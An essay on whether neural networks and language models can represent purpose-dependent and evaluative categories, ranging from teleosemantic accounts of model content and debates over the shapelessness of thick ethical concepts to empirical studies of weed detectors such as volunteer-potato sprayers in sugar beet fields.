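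Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two ways a model could meet the condition about selection. The more straightforward is preference fine-tuning, in which people compare a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If raters prefer accurate answers, the states that help the model give accurate answers will persist because of the information they carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière say much the same about harmlessness, since a model can avoid harmful answers only if it is sensitive to what its answers might cause.

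The other route is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that there are far more descriptions than situations, so a network of limited size can predict more by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello, which developed states that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in these states, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this argument more tentatively, and expect it to hold only in limited domains, because ordinary text doesn't follow strict rules as game transcripts do.

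If the argument from efficiency works, it may work better for purposes than for looks. What someone writes about mint depends on what they want from it. A gardener who planted it will probably mention tea, and one whose lawn it has overrun will mention a spade. The shape of the leaves makes little difference to either text. So a model will predict the next words better if it tracks what the writer wants, and it often doesn't need to track what the plant looks like.

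A model's states could be about something outside text without standing for a purpose. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside worries about the determinacy of content as misguided, because they hold that theories of representation are scientific theories, which should explain how systems behave. But whether a state means "unwanted plant" or "plant that people complain about" is a question of determinacy, just like whether a state means "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". In a later Brains Blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they acknowledge that the contents of a model's states may be "partly or fully alien" and need not match any human concept.

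### What a rater's approval selects for

Critics have mostly attacked the argument from fine-tuning. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should decide whether a model's states have content when most of the model's abilities come from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is a separate matter from how impressive the system is.

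An example from biology supports their reply. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection had shaped for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Later selection can change the function of a part it didn't build, but only if it acts on that part. If no rater's choice ever depended on a particular state, fine-tuning may have left that state unchanged without selecting it for anything. Someone who claims that fine-tuning gave a model's state for *harm* its content would need to show that the state affected which answers the raters preferred.

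*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, raises a more serious objection. It concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. On this view, the states would not represent the world itself at either stage. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a related conclusion by treating a language model as the kind of model that scientists build. He argues that it represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have defined.

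Williams gives an example where the facts differ from what people believe. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but right about what people are likely to write. Raters who hadn't heard the news would also keep approving "Warsaw".

When a rater believes something false, the training still rewards a model for agreeing, so on Millikan's rule the state stands for the rater's belief and not the fact. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the belief is only the means by which the fact affects the training, just as light is only the means by which a fly affects a frog's eye. But the frog gets nothing to eat when its eye receives light in the pattern of a fly and there is no fly, whereas the model is rewarded even when the rater is wrong. The ICML paper therefore seems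 to be right about facts that raters judge by their own opinion.

It is less clearly right about training in which something other than an opinion determines success. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models that control robots and learn from images, language and records of movement together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help to choose actions that have the intended effect on the world. Giving a model a camera would not be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, represents things in the world in the required sense, because its training rewarded only finding the right match.

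The gap between what a rater believes and what is true can also be narrower for purposes than for facts that don't depend on the rater, such as Poland's capital. Whether a plant is a weed depends largely on what the gardener wants. If the gardener is also the rater, a state that training selected for agreement with her verdicts comes close to standing for the plants she wants gone. She can still be wrong, for instance if she calls a seedling a weed when it is a lupin she sowed herself.

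Developers usually hire raters to judge whether an answer would harm somebody else, whose interests the raters have to guess. By the same reasoning, the state would stand for what raters consider harmful, which could matter a lot if developers optimize a system against the raters' judgments.

### Is the connection to the world borrowed?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks that teleosemantics does not apply to language models. A frog that misjudges a fly goes hungry, so the animal that has the internal states also suffers from their errors. In fine-tuning, the raters interact with the world while the model only receives a score, so the model's connection to the world derives from theirs.

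Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's state is coupled to the fly and stops if someone takes the fly away. A language model's states about fire come from fires that other people saw long ago, and do not change when a fire starts or goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model from Earth. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a lethal near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air until they have written enough new text to retrain it.

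Neither point seems decisive alone. A sniffer dog's standard of success also comes from someone else, since a handler decides when it gets a treat, but its alert is still about explosives. People who have only read about uranium can think about it without any coupling to it. However, the dog can smell the explosives, and the readers interact with many other things, while a model trained on text has neither a stake of its own nor a coupling to the world. The objection is therefore stronger against language models than either example suggests. It is weaker against a weed detector. The detector gains nothing from dead weeds, but its state R stops when someone removes the thistle.

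The Mars example is weaker than it looks. On a teleosemantic view, the model gives bad advice there because selection fitted its states to conditions on Earth, so those states would still be about the world, but out of date. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets has a similar problem. The settlers could also tell the model where they are, and if it uses the information in its prompt, it might stop recommending fresh air.

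*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter the training data and the ratings as they please, so nothing guarantees that a model's states will stay connected to the world. This is also true of the weed detector. If the annotators relabelled every thistle as a crop, further training would make R follow the labels. But representation doesn't require such a guarantee, because by teleosemantic standards a state that could never be wrong wouldn't represent anything.

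Williams considers whether a network's internal states can get their content from how they relate to one another. Researchers have found, for example, that language models' internal states for colour words resemble and differ from one another in roughly the way the colours do. Williams does not think such a match is enough for representation, because almost any two structures match in some respect. The match must also be exploited, which means that the network's processing must depend on the relations between its states, and its success at some task must depend on how closely those relations match the ones in the world.

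There is some evidence that processing does depend on them. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how models answer questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the model adds a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added this vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

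It is harder to show whether success depends on the match with the world, because language already mirrors the world to some extent. A model might succeed because its states match how people use colour words, and match the colours themselves only as a by-product. Williams argues that training history determines which task the model is performing, so what raters reward matters here too.

Williams's two requirements suggest an experiment on purposes. A researcher could ask a gardener how much she wants to be rid of each of thirty plants, give a model a description of her garden and her plans, and check whether the distances between the model's states for those plants match her answers. The researcher would then alter the distances to see whether the model's advice changes. A gardener who grows nettles for butterflies and wants to get rid of her roses would make a better test than a typical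 gardener, whose wishes would mostly agree with what people generally write about these plants. If the advice suits her better when the model's states match her ranking more closely, the match is helping the model to succeed, and the usual reputation of nettles and roses cannot explain the result.

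## Whether someone who does not share the purpose can learn the category

A language model might rank plants by how much a gardener wants to be rid of them, although it has no such wish itself. Some philosophers doubt that an outsider can learn every category this way. It may be impossible to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing the interest behind it, an idea that Bernard Williams first heard from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot at a seminar in the 1950s, according to *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011). If that is true of *cruel*, a machine with no concern about cruelty could memorise people's verdicts but would misjudge new cases.

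Thick concepts such as *cruel* and *selfish* seem to both describe an act and evaluate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a selfish act has to involve someone giving herself a certain priority over others, whereas someone who calls an act *bad*, a thin concept, says very little about what it was like. So an outsider might hope to learn the descriptive part of a thick concept and leave the evaluation to people who care about it.

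### The outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that a value judgment may have no descriptive part that can be learned separately from the attitude it expresses. He was replying to R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who, as he read them, split a value judgment into detecting an ordinary feature of the world and having an attitude towards it. If they were right, someone without the attitude could still detect the feature.

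McDowell accepts that evaluative differences depend on other differences, a relation that philosophers call supervenience. If one remark is cruel and another is not, something else must differ too, such as the words, the hearer or what the speaker knew. Let d be a full description of a situation in non-evaluative terms. Supervenience then guarantees that

if d₁ = d₂, then cruel(d₁) = cruel(d₂)

McDowell thinks there may be no way to group exactly the cruel situations together without using the concept of cruelty. A new word for them might not help, because people might have to master the word *cruel* before they could learn the new one. This is the thesis of shapelessness: the things an evaluative concept covers have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluative terms.

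In Margaret Little's examples, someone might be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a person who is easily hurt, or forgetting to send a friend a party invitation, but the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. Pain alone doesn't separate these cases, since the needle may hurt more than the missed party. Not caring about the pain doesn't separate them either, since a bored doctor who carries out a necessary spinal tap isn't cruel. "Pain inflicted without a good reason" works better, but only because *good* is an evaluative word.

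Roberts makes the argument by imagining an outsider who watches insiders use an evaluative word and tries to copy their usage without engaging with their evaluations. If the things the insiders apply the word to shared a non-evaluative property, the outsider could detect it and apply the word to new cases. It seems implausible that an outsider could do this, and one ready explanation is that the things share no such property.

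Roberts recognises another possible explanation, which is that the property exists but is very hard to find. On one analysis she considers, a tactful act is good because of certain properties to do with other people's feelings, but the meaning of "tactful" does not specify which. An outsider would then be unlikely to work out the pattern, since both leaving a conversation quietly and interrupting someone who is about to make a blunder can be tactful. Defenders of shapelessness have to say that finding the pattern is impossible, and the story about the outsider doesn't support that claim any better than the weaker claim that finding it is hard. McDowell says only that he is removing a prejudice against shapelessness. Simon Kirchin, who has defended the thesis, concludes that it is true for all we know. Väyrynen replies in *Shapelessness in Context* that what we know is also compatible with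 its being false.

The argument has little force for *weed*. Someone can say that the grower wants a plant gone without endorsing that wish, so the statement counts as a non-evaluative description. An outsider who hates beets could therefore learn which plants in a beet field are weeds if somebody tells him what the grower wants. Knowing what someone wants is less help with *cruel* or *kind*. In one of Kirchin's examples, refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, and giving it to her might be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. An outsider who knew everything the child wanted would still have to judge which of her interests mattered most in that situation.

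### Learning from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to this line of thought in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They were arguing against moral particularists, who hold that whether an act is right depends on the features of the particular case and that no principles determine it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, their argument starts from the fact that a word such as *right* applies to an unlimited number of possible acts. People are finite and learn the word from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it competently to new ones. This would be possible, they argued, only if the acts had something in common that people could recognize.

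This common element could be complicated. Wittgenstein held that no single feature unites all games, which resemble one another in overlapping ways. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that games would still share the disjunctive property of having feature F₁ or F₂ or F₃. They add that if right acts had nothing in common at the natural level, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" consistently.

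Their example of a broken promise shows how closely moral judgments follow the facts. We think it was wrong to break the promise until we learn that doing so saved a life, and we think it wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. The broken promise matters less in some of these situations than in others, but a simple rule that weighs promises against lives would produce all three judgments.

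In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) defends shapelessness against this reply with several other accounts of how people learn concepts. One comes from the particularist Jonathan Dancy, who appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. On this account, people learn *bird* by learning typical features, such as flying and having feathers. A penguin can't fly, but it has enough of the other features to count as a bird. People identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds, which is hard to explain if they are checking for something that all birds share equally.

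Prototypes show that a category's members need not share any single feature, but they don't show that the members share no pattern. Give each typical feature a number fᵢ, which is 1 if the animal has it and 0 if it doesn't, and a weight wᵢ for its importance. "Has enough of the typical features" then means

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ > t

for some threshold t. Every bird passes this test, and a single unit in a neural network could compute it. If the features of cruel acts were non-evaluative, a prototype of cruelty would give the outsider exactly the sort of thing that shapelessness rules out.

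Tsu also mentions John Horty's work on default rules, such as "birds fly", which people apply until they learn of an exception. A finite list of defaults and exceptions is again a pattern, but particularists suspect that in ethics the list never ends. For example, killing is wrong except in self-defence, but that exception doesn't cover excessive self-defence, and this limit may have exceptions of its own.

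Tsu also uses the example of jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They differ in structure and chemistry, yet people apply the word consistently. Tsu thinks that "either jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to count as a shape. That seems fair if the question is whether morality has principles, but a learner with samples of both minerals would have no trouble learning the category. A learner fails on a disjunction only when there are too many disjuncts to sample and nothing indicates that the new ones belong with the old.

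The reply that Tsu takes from McDowell explains competence differently. Chinese observers might recognise filial piety when an elderly man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not know why anyone calls them pious. On this view, people apply the word to new cases in the same way because they share interests and feelings, so the acts are united by the people who classify them. This would explain how humans learn the word even if the acts themselves have no shape. However, people's responses are also part of the world and have their own regularities, so a foreigner who studied the families as well as the dances would have much more to learn from.

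### A network that classifies killings

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy held that people can learn moral concepts from instances even if the instances don't share the kind of similarities that particularists reject. He suggested that artificial neural networks might show how such learning works without moral principles.

The philosopher Guarini tested the suggestion and in 2013 reported results from a network with 24 hidden units, the units between input and output. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die. There were six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network received a case one phrase at a time and had to output 1 if the act was permissible and −1 if it was not. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

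The network's internal states were orderly, although nobody had given it a moral rule. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards one end of the main axis along which the hidden activity varied, while self-defence, the relief of extreme suffering and escape from an imposed burden moved it towards the other. When Guarini replaced the word for the action with a meaningless input and left "freedom from imposed burden" as the consequence, the network output "permissible". It output "impermissible" when the case was only that Jack kills Jill, which had never appeared in training by itself.

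The network classed killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible in all 33 such test cases. But when Guarini examined the hidden-unit activity for one case of this kind, it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, using a distance measure that accounts for how widely each group is spread. Guarini infers that the two features had opposing effects throughout, and that the escape outweighed the killing in the hidden units but was outweighed by it at the output.

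On this reading, the network had learned contributory standards, which fix whether a feature counts for or against an act but let the amount vary from case to case. This reading conflicts with the more radical kind of particularism, on which "killing to escape a burden" might count as an indivisible whole. It is compatible with a milder view, because other features can strengthen or weaken a reason. For instance, planning a killing in advance usually makes it worse, but careful planning in a just war might make the killing less bad by keeping it under control.

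The experiment is weak evidence that an outsider can learn the category. Its inputs included "revenge", "innocents" and "imposed burden", which people had already chosen because they matter morally, and *innocent* is itself an evaluative word. The network never had to recognise revenge from a neutral account of what someone did. The experiment also used so few motives and consequences, with labels that seem to follow a consistent moral view, that the network was bound to have a pattern to find.

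Neural networks may do more to help the other side of the dispute, Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Tsu cites Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern would have to be short and clear for a finite mind to learn it, and nobody has produced a short, clear pattern even for *game*. But trained networks regularly learn patterns that not even the people who trained them can write down. *Rules*, which treats moral knowledge as a skill like a pianist's or a chess master's, draws on models from computational neuroscience to explain how people store and apply it. If that account is right, Jackson, Pettit and Smith can claim that people have learned a pattern without having to produce it.

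### Horses resist definition too

Väyrynen accepts for the sake of argument that nobody could say what cruel acts have in common without using *cruel* or some understanding of it, but denies that this has anything to do with values. Philosophers have struggled to define even *horse* or *red* in other terms. *Painful* seems to require an understanding of pain, though it isn't an evaluative word. Biologists' terms for body structures may also be hard to define in other terms. Knocking out a gene sometimes makes no difference to how a structure develops, because other genes do the same job, while removing a few cells can ruin it. There may therefore be no molecular description that fits every instance.

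Dancy had already conceded that the difficulty extends beyond ethics to concepts that reflect some human interest. Väyrynen takes these to include *funny*, *tasty* and perhaps *knife*. But *horse* and the biologists' terms don't depend on human interests, so the difficulty must have a more general cause.

Roberts offers a possible answer. She says that all animals share the property of being an animal, which is non-evaluative even if they share nothing at a more basic level, whereas the property that unites cruel acts is evaluative. This difference may matter for the metaphysics of value, but it matters less for a learner, who in both cases has to generalise from examples without a definition. Image classifiers recognise horses very well without having received a definition of *horse* in other terms, so the lack of such a definition for *cruel* is poor evidence that a machine can't learn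 it.

Väyrynen also points out that many evaluative words are sensitive to context, like *old*. An old bumblebee and an old redwood may have no age in common, and no one expects to learn what counts as old for redwoods by studying bees. Once the context is settled, the word may have an ordinary shape. Suppose the context makes someone selfish if she prefers a benefit for herself to a benefit ten units larger for other people. One can understand that preference without thinking about selfishness. The same goes for *good philosopher* after a hiring committee has agreed how much weight to give to clarity, originality and rigour.

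In the notation C(x, k, g), where x is the case, k the setting and g the goal, words defined by a purpose seem to follow no pattern if a learner sees only x and pools cases from many settings and goals. The pattern may be simple once k and g are fixed. The committee still has to choose its weights, and an outsider who doesn't know what its members care about will find that choice hard to predict.

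### Patterns that are missing and patterns that are long

In Väyrynen's description, an outsider knows that insiders apply the word to acts (a) to (c) and withhold it from (d) to (f), and she has to decide whether it applies to (g) to (i). Her task resembles a classifier's, with the first six acts as training data and the last three as a test. Shapelessness therefore implies something about her accuracy on new cases, but she could fail the test for several reasons.

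Suppose thirty yes-or-no features describe every act, so that there are 2³⁰ (more than a billion) different acts. If someone decided the verdict on each act by tossing a coin, there would be no pattern to learn. A learner trained on a million labelled acts would know the verdicts on fewer than one in a thousand and could only guess at the rest. Training on more labelled acts would add only the verdicts on those acts.

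Suppose that an act is cruel if its weighted features add up to more than some threshold. If the rule has thirty weights and a cut-off, a learner can usually approximate it well from a few thousand examples. With thirty million weights and features that interact, nobody could state the rule even in a book, but a large network might still learn it. In the earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. A pattern can be real and learnable without being surveyable, and Väyrynen notes that a pattern too complex for language or thought would not establish shapelessness.

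A rule can also be short and hard to learn. Let an act count as cruel if an odd number of the thirty features are present. Each feature then reverses the verdict, so none of them consistently counts for or against cruelty, as in the most radical forms of particularism. Standard training methods for neural networks usually fail to find this rule. A program that expects a rule about odd and even numbers, and only has to work out which features it involves, needs little more than thirty examples. What a learner can find depends on what it expects, and a shared form of life may help people in this way, by leading them to expect the same groupings. (A learner with very different interests might settle on categories that we would find alien.)

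A failed test can't show that the pattern is absent, because the learner may have had too few examples or the wrong expectations. Success would be more informative. A researcher could train a system on neutral descriptions of kicks and insults, labeled "cruel" or "not cruel", and test it on acts of neglect. If it did well on several new kinds of act, that would be evidence against the claim that no outsider can apply the category correctly to new cases. The descriptions would have to avoid words such as *humiliate*, which would give the system an insider's evaluation along with the facts. A talk abstract from IPM, a research institute in Tehran, makes a similar distinction between versions of particularism and argues that the more radical ones would be an obstacle to neural networks as well as to hand-written rules. If moral verdicts had no pattern, switching from rules to learning would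 not help.

### Learning from the insiders' arguments

An image classifier that learns from bare labels is close to Roberts's outsider. If annotators sort thousands of photographs into "cruel" and "not cruel", the classifier receives their verdicts but not their reasons. It may learn that photographs of people in white coats holding needles are not cruel, a rule that fails when the person in the white coat is a torturer. The classifier also has less evidence than the outsider, who can stay and watch what happens next.

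Language models learn from text in which people who share the purpose explain their judgments. One person writes that a spinal tap wasn't cruel because the child might have had meningitis. Another calls a forgotten invitation an honest mistake, and a third replies that it was the second year running. McDowell's argument is about someone who has no evaluative information, but this text contains a lot of it. So even if shapelessness is true, the argument doesn't show that a language model can't learn *cruel*.

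The idea that Williams heard from Murdoch and Foot would still exclude the model, because it requires a learner to share the insiders' interest. But the story about the outsider supports a weaker requirement, that the learner take account of the insiders' evaluations when applying the word. An anthropologist can do that for a code of honour she finds ridiculous. A model that predicts what people will say about an insult may have to do something similar, whether or not it has concerns of its own.

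A sceptic could reply that the reasons in the text use other evaluative words, such as *mean*, *unfair* and *deserved*. A model might learn which of these words go together without being able to tell whether they apply to an event described in neutral terms. Philosophical argument can't settle whether models have this limitation, but researchers have begun to measure it for *harm*.

Agreeing with insiders isn't quite the same as having the concept, either. Väyrynen stresses that competent insiders can be wrong about which things a word correctly applies to. An outsider who perfectly mimicked the crowd at a bear-baiting would learn not to call it cruel, and a classifier trained only on the crowd's labels would learn the same mistake. Written arguments give a learner a chance to do better, because a reason often covers cases that nobody had in mind. For example, the argument that baiting is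 cruel because the bear feels pain and gets nothing in return is also relevant to how people treat lobsters.

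## What weed and pest detectors learn from images

Most weed detectors learn from photographs in which someone has labelled the plants. The labels record which plants people consider weeds but not why, and the concept *weed* is simple enough that we can work out how much a detector can learn from such labels.

Dutch farmers often grow sugar beet in fields that previously held potatoes. Tubers missed by the potato harvest can survive a mild winter and come up among the beets as "volunteer" potatoes. *Colour based detection of volunteer potatoes as weeds in sugar beet fields* (Nieuwenhuizen, Tang and colleagues, 2007) mentions infestations of up to 80,000 plants per hectare, which can take 30 hours per hectare to clear by hand. Five volunteers per square metre can reduce the beet yield by up to 16.5 tonnes per hectare, according to *Advanced classification of volunteer potato in a sugar beet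 field* (Suh, 2018). Volunteers also spread late blight to other farmers' potatoes, and Dutch law requires growers to remove them before 1 July, leaving at most two per square metre. They therefore count as weeds partly because of the neighbours' purposes, not just the beet grower's.

### What a picture of the plant leaves open

Suppose that 70 percent of the potato plants in a set of photographs are crop and 30 percent are volunteers, that each photograph shows only the plant, and that the two groups look alike. As with the mint plants, a classifier can do no better than call them all crop, which scores 70 percent and catches no weeds. The uncertainty that remains about each plant is

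H = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. This is as much as there was before anyone looked at the photograph.

Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because a machine that sprays some fraction of the potato plants will on average hit that same fraction of both the weeds and the crop, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.5. A grower who loses more than 7/3 times as much from a missed weed as from a dead crop plant would do best to spray every potato plant, which doesn't require a camera.

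Now suppose the photographs also show whether each plant stands in a sown row, and that this cue to purpose correctly identifies 95 percent of the crop plants and 95 percent of the weeds. A classifier that follows the cue is 95 percent accurate. The remaining uncertainty falls to 0.26 bits, about 70 percent less than with the plant's appearance alone.

When the farmers change how they sow, the classifier's accuracy drops to 50 percent, because the cue from the rows is now right only half the time. It would get 70 percent by ignoring the rows. The potato plants look the same as before, and the farmers still want to remove the same ones.

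### Labelling by species

The 0.88 bits of uncertainty come from mixing photographs of different fields. In a beet field, almost every potato plant is a weed, so little uncertainty remains and a system only has to tell potatoes from beets. Researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands have built several systems that work this way.

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues used colour alone to distinguish volunteer potatoes from beets. In spring 2005 they pushed a camera through two beet fields, taking 100 images in the first and 220 in the second. They chose five training images at random from each field. An algorithm grouped the plant pixels by colour, and a person marked which groups were potato. Applying two methods to each of the five images produced ten classifiers per field. The team set each classifier's cut-off to mistake about 5 percent of the beets for potatoes. The best classifier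 in the first field found 49 percent of the volunteer potatoes, and the best in the second found 97 percent.

The team trained separate classifiers for each field, so these figures do not show a failure to transfer from one field to another. The purpose was the same in both fields, and Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues attribute the difference to sunshine in the first, which cast shadows and washed out the colours, and to its smaller beets. The choice of training image mattered too. Eight of the ten classifiers for the second field found more than 80 percent of the volunteers. The other two, both trained on an image where the beets and potatoes were almost the same green, found 55 percent and none.

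Later systems coped better with changing light. Suh worked with images of beets and volunteers in daylight of varying strength. A network that had already learned from other images, and that Suh then trained further on pictures of these plants, reached an accuracy of 98.7 percent. (Suh separated the plants by hand and left out overlapping ones, so a robot in a field would probably do worse.)

Ruigrok, van Henten and colleagues (2020), in *Application-Specific Evaluation of a Weed-Detection Algorithm for Plant-Specific Spraying*, tested a complete robot. Its network draws a box around each plant and labels it "sugar beet" or "potato", and a controller sprays weedkiller on every box labelled "potato". In a field test, the robot controlled 96 percent of the volunteer potatoes and killed 3 percent of the beets. On single images, the network found only 57 percent of the plants it should have found.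 The robot did much better because its images overlap, so it photographs each plant up to three times, and a single detection is enough to open a nozzle.

This network learned to tell beets from potatoes. Engineers specified in the controller that potatoes are the weeds. Nothing in the training favours interpreting the detector's state as representing plants that are unwanted where they grow. In a potato field with a few stray beets, someone could reverse the setting and use the same network. If nobody did, the robot would spray the crop and spare the weeds, and a more accurate network would do more damage.

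The "volunteer" plants in the test grew from tubers that Ruigrok and colleagues had planted at random places among the beets, so in one sense somebody wanted each of them there. This made no difference to the network, because its labels were for species. Half of the plots also contained barley, which growers in that area sow among young beets to protect them from blowing sand. Barley is a crop in other fields, but here it was neither the crop nor a weed, and the network had no label for it.

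The Garford spot sprayer is even simpler. According to Farming Portal's *Tackling volunteer potatoes with Garford spot sprayer*, its cameras do not recognise plants, but the operator can set the shade of the crop and the shade of the weeds.

The rule "potato means weed" works in many places besides beet fields. In *A Mobile Field Robot with Vision-Based Detection of Volunteer Potato Plants*, for example, van Evert, van der Heijden and colleagues (2006) built a robot from an electric toy truck to detect volunteer potatoes in maize. The rule fails where potatoes are the crop, but a dataset from beet and maize fields would not show this. Hasan, Sohel and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Weed Detection from Images*, point out that a crop in one setting can be a weed in another. Their table of previous studies lists each study's crops and weeds by species where the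 study names them. Most researchers handle the problem this way, by having people decide which species are weeds before training begins.

### Rows and spacing

A farmer's purposes also show in how the field is laid out. One of Suh's datasets had images of 200 beets and 200 volunteers. All the beets stood in the sown rows, as did 55 of the volunteers. A rule that labels every plant in a row a beet and every other plant a volunteer is therefore right 86.3 percent of the time without using the leaves. Its only errors are the 55 volunteers in the rows, because position doesn't distinguish those weeds from the beets.

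Suh also combined the row cue with an earlier classifier that counted small local patterns in greyscale images, which raised accuracy from 92.3 to 96.5 percent. The cue mainly protected the beet crop. The number of beets mistaken for potatoes fell from 14 to none, but the number of potatoes mistaken for beets fell only from 17 to 14. Suh measured the plants' distances from the rows by hand, and the cue would be noisier in an automatic system.

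Crop rows can replace species labels. *A Rapidly Deployable Classification System using Visual Data* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) describes a system by De Rainville and colleagues whose only assumption is that the crop grows in rows. The system treats every plant outside the rows as a weed, uses this to learn what the crop and the weeds look like, and then classifies the plants inside the rows. It classified crop plants with an average accuracy of 94 percent across two crops. Wendel and Underwood's system similarly uses the rows to label its own training data.

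These systems are given less information than the Wageningen robot, but that information is closer to the farmer's purpose. In a potato field with stray beets, a system like De Rainville's should learn to treat the beets as weeds, whereas a species detector with its old settings would label the beets as crop and the potatoes as weeds. But the method works only if the plants the farmer wants grow in visible rows. Hall and colleagues note that it is no use in a fallow field or when the crop is too young for the rows to show.

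A network can also learn the planting layout. Farmers sow beets at regular intervals, while weeds come up more or less anywhere. In *Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection*, Lottes, Behley and colleagues gave a network five successive images from along a row so that it could learn the spacing. People had labelled the crops and weeds in the training images but had not programmed in the spacing.

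To test whether the network could use spacing alone, the team made artificial images in which every plant in a sequence was a blob of the same size. Some weeds stood in the crop row, so the network couldn't rely only on distance from the row to tell crops from weeds. It had an F1 score of 93.6, compared with 47.3 for a version that saw one image at a time. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most of the plants and most of its detections are right. The network found 84 percent of the weeds in the row, while the single-image version found 9 percent.

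This is close to the ideal hard negative, because the experiment holds the plant x fixed and varies the setting k. However, it doesn't vary the goal g separately. A grower might sow mustard in rows in autumn to protect the soil, then want it gone in spring so she can sow beets. When her goal changes, the mustard is still in the same rows at the same spacing, so a network that relies on spacing would still classify it as a crop.

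### What goes wrong in a new field

Detectors often fail on images from a new place or year, even when they are used for the same purpose. Lottes and colleagues trained their networks on 2016 images of a beet field near Bonn. A plain network without the spacing component scored an F1 of 96.7 on other images from the same dataset, but 72.5 on Bonn images from 2017 and 69.3 on images from near Stuttgart. These were all beet fields, so the drop must come from differences in things like soil, weed species, lighting and plant size. The full system, which uses spacing and evens out differences in brightness and colour, scored 96.9, 86.6 and 92.4 on the same three tests. Spacing probably helped because farmers at both sites sow beets in much the same way.

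Transfer between crops is usually worse. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors across four sets of weed images, including drone images of soybean and cotton fields. It used mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the weeds, places boxes accurately and ranks correct detections above false ones. On the soybean images, a detector trained on soybean scored 76.8 and one trained on cotton scored 57.8. On the cotton images, even the detector trained on cotton scored only 37.4, and the one trained on soybean scored 7.5. Most of the other transfers scored in single digits. The better ones were between datasets whose weeds were of the same species or appeared at a similar size.

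Labels from the new field often helped. After further training on five labelled soybean images, the cotton detector's average score rose from 57.8 to 66.7, and with 25 images it reached 80.0. But 25 labelled cotton images brought the soybean detector to only 9.4.

In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on each of seven public datasets and tested it on all seven. On a stricter version of the same measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.603 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 0.148 when they did not. The highest score between different datasets, 0.562, came from training on a dataset of five weed species and testing on one that contains only Palmer amaranth, one of the five.

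The fall from 0.603 to 0.148 doesn't show that the detectors never learned what a weed is, because the crop, the weed species, the camera and the style of annotation all differ between datasets. A detector that had fully learned the farmers' purposes might still miss small weeds in drone images. Zdraveska and colleagues counted a detection on a crop plant as an error, so the average would include any mistakes about plants that are weeds in one dataset and crops in another, but it doesn't separate them from other errors. Some plants can be either. The researchers who made one of the seven datasets sowed its "weeds" themselves, including mustard and ryegrass, which other farmers grow on purpose.

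None of these studies changes only the purpose. Doing so should cause a different kind of failure than bad light does. Bad light makes beets and potatoes harder to tell apart, which pushes a detector's AUC towards 0.5. Switching the crop from beets to potatoes changes which plant is the weed, but the plants remain as easy to tell apart as before. A detector that had an AUC of 0.98 when potatoes were the weeds would then have an AUC of 0.02.

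A change of purpose needs a different remedy from a change in appearance. Prabhakar and colleagues also tried methods that adapt a detector using unlabelled images from the new field, one of which trains the network to represent both fields alike. This method gave mixed results for changes in appearance, and there is no reason to expect it to help with a change of purpose. If the network represents a potato plant the same way in both fields, it will classify the plant as a weed in both. A few labelled images would be more useful, because the labels record what people want in the new field.

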